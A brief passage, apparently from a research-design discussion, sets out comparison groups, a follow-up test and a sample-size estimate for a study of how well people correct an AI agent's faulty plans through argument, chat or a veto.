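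The comparison groups matter as much as the measures. One group should use ordinary chat and another should have only a veto button, since both take less work than a formal dialogue. The researchers also need results for people planning without the agent and for the agent acting without objections, to find out whether working together helps. They should present a similar plan a week later to see whether the correction has lasted and whether it now wrongly blocks a deletion.

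If each person judged one faulty plan, such a study would need about 170 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between correction rates of 65% and 50%. Comparing argument, chat and a veto would therefore take about 510 participants, close to the 507 in the debate experiments.
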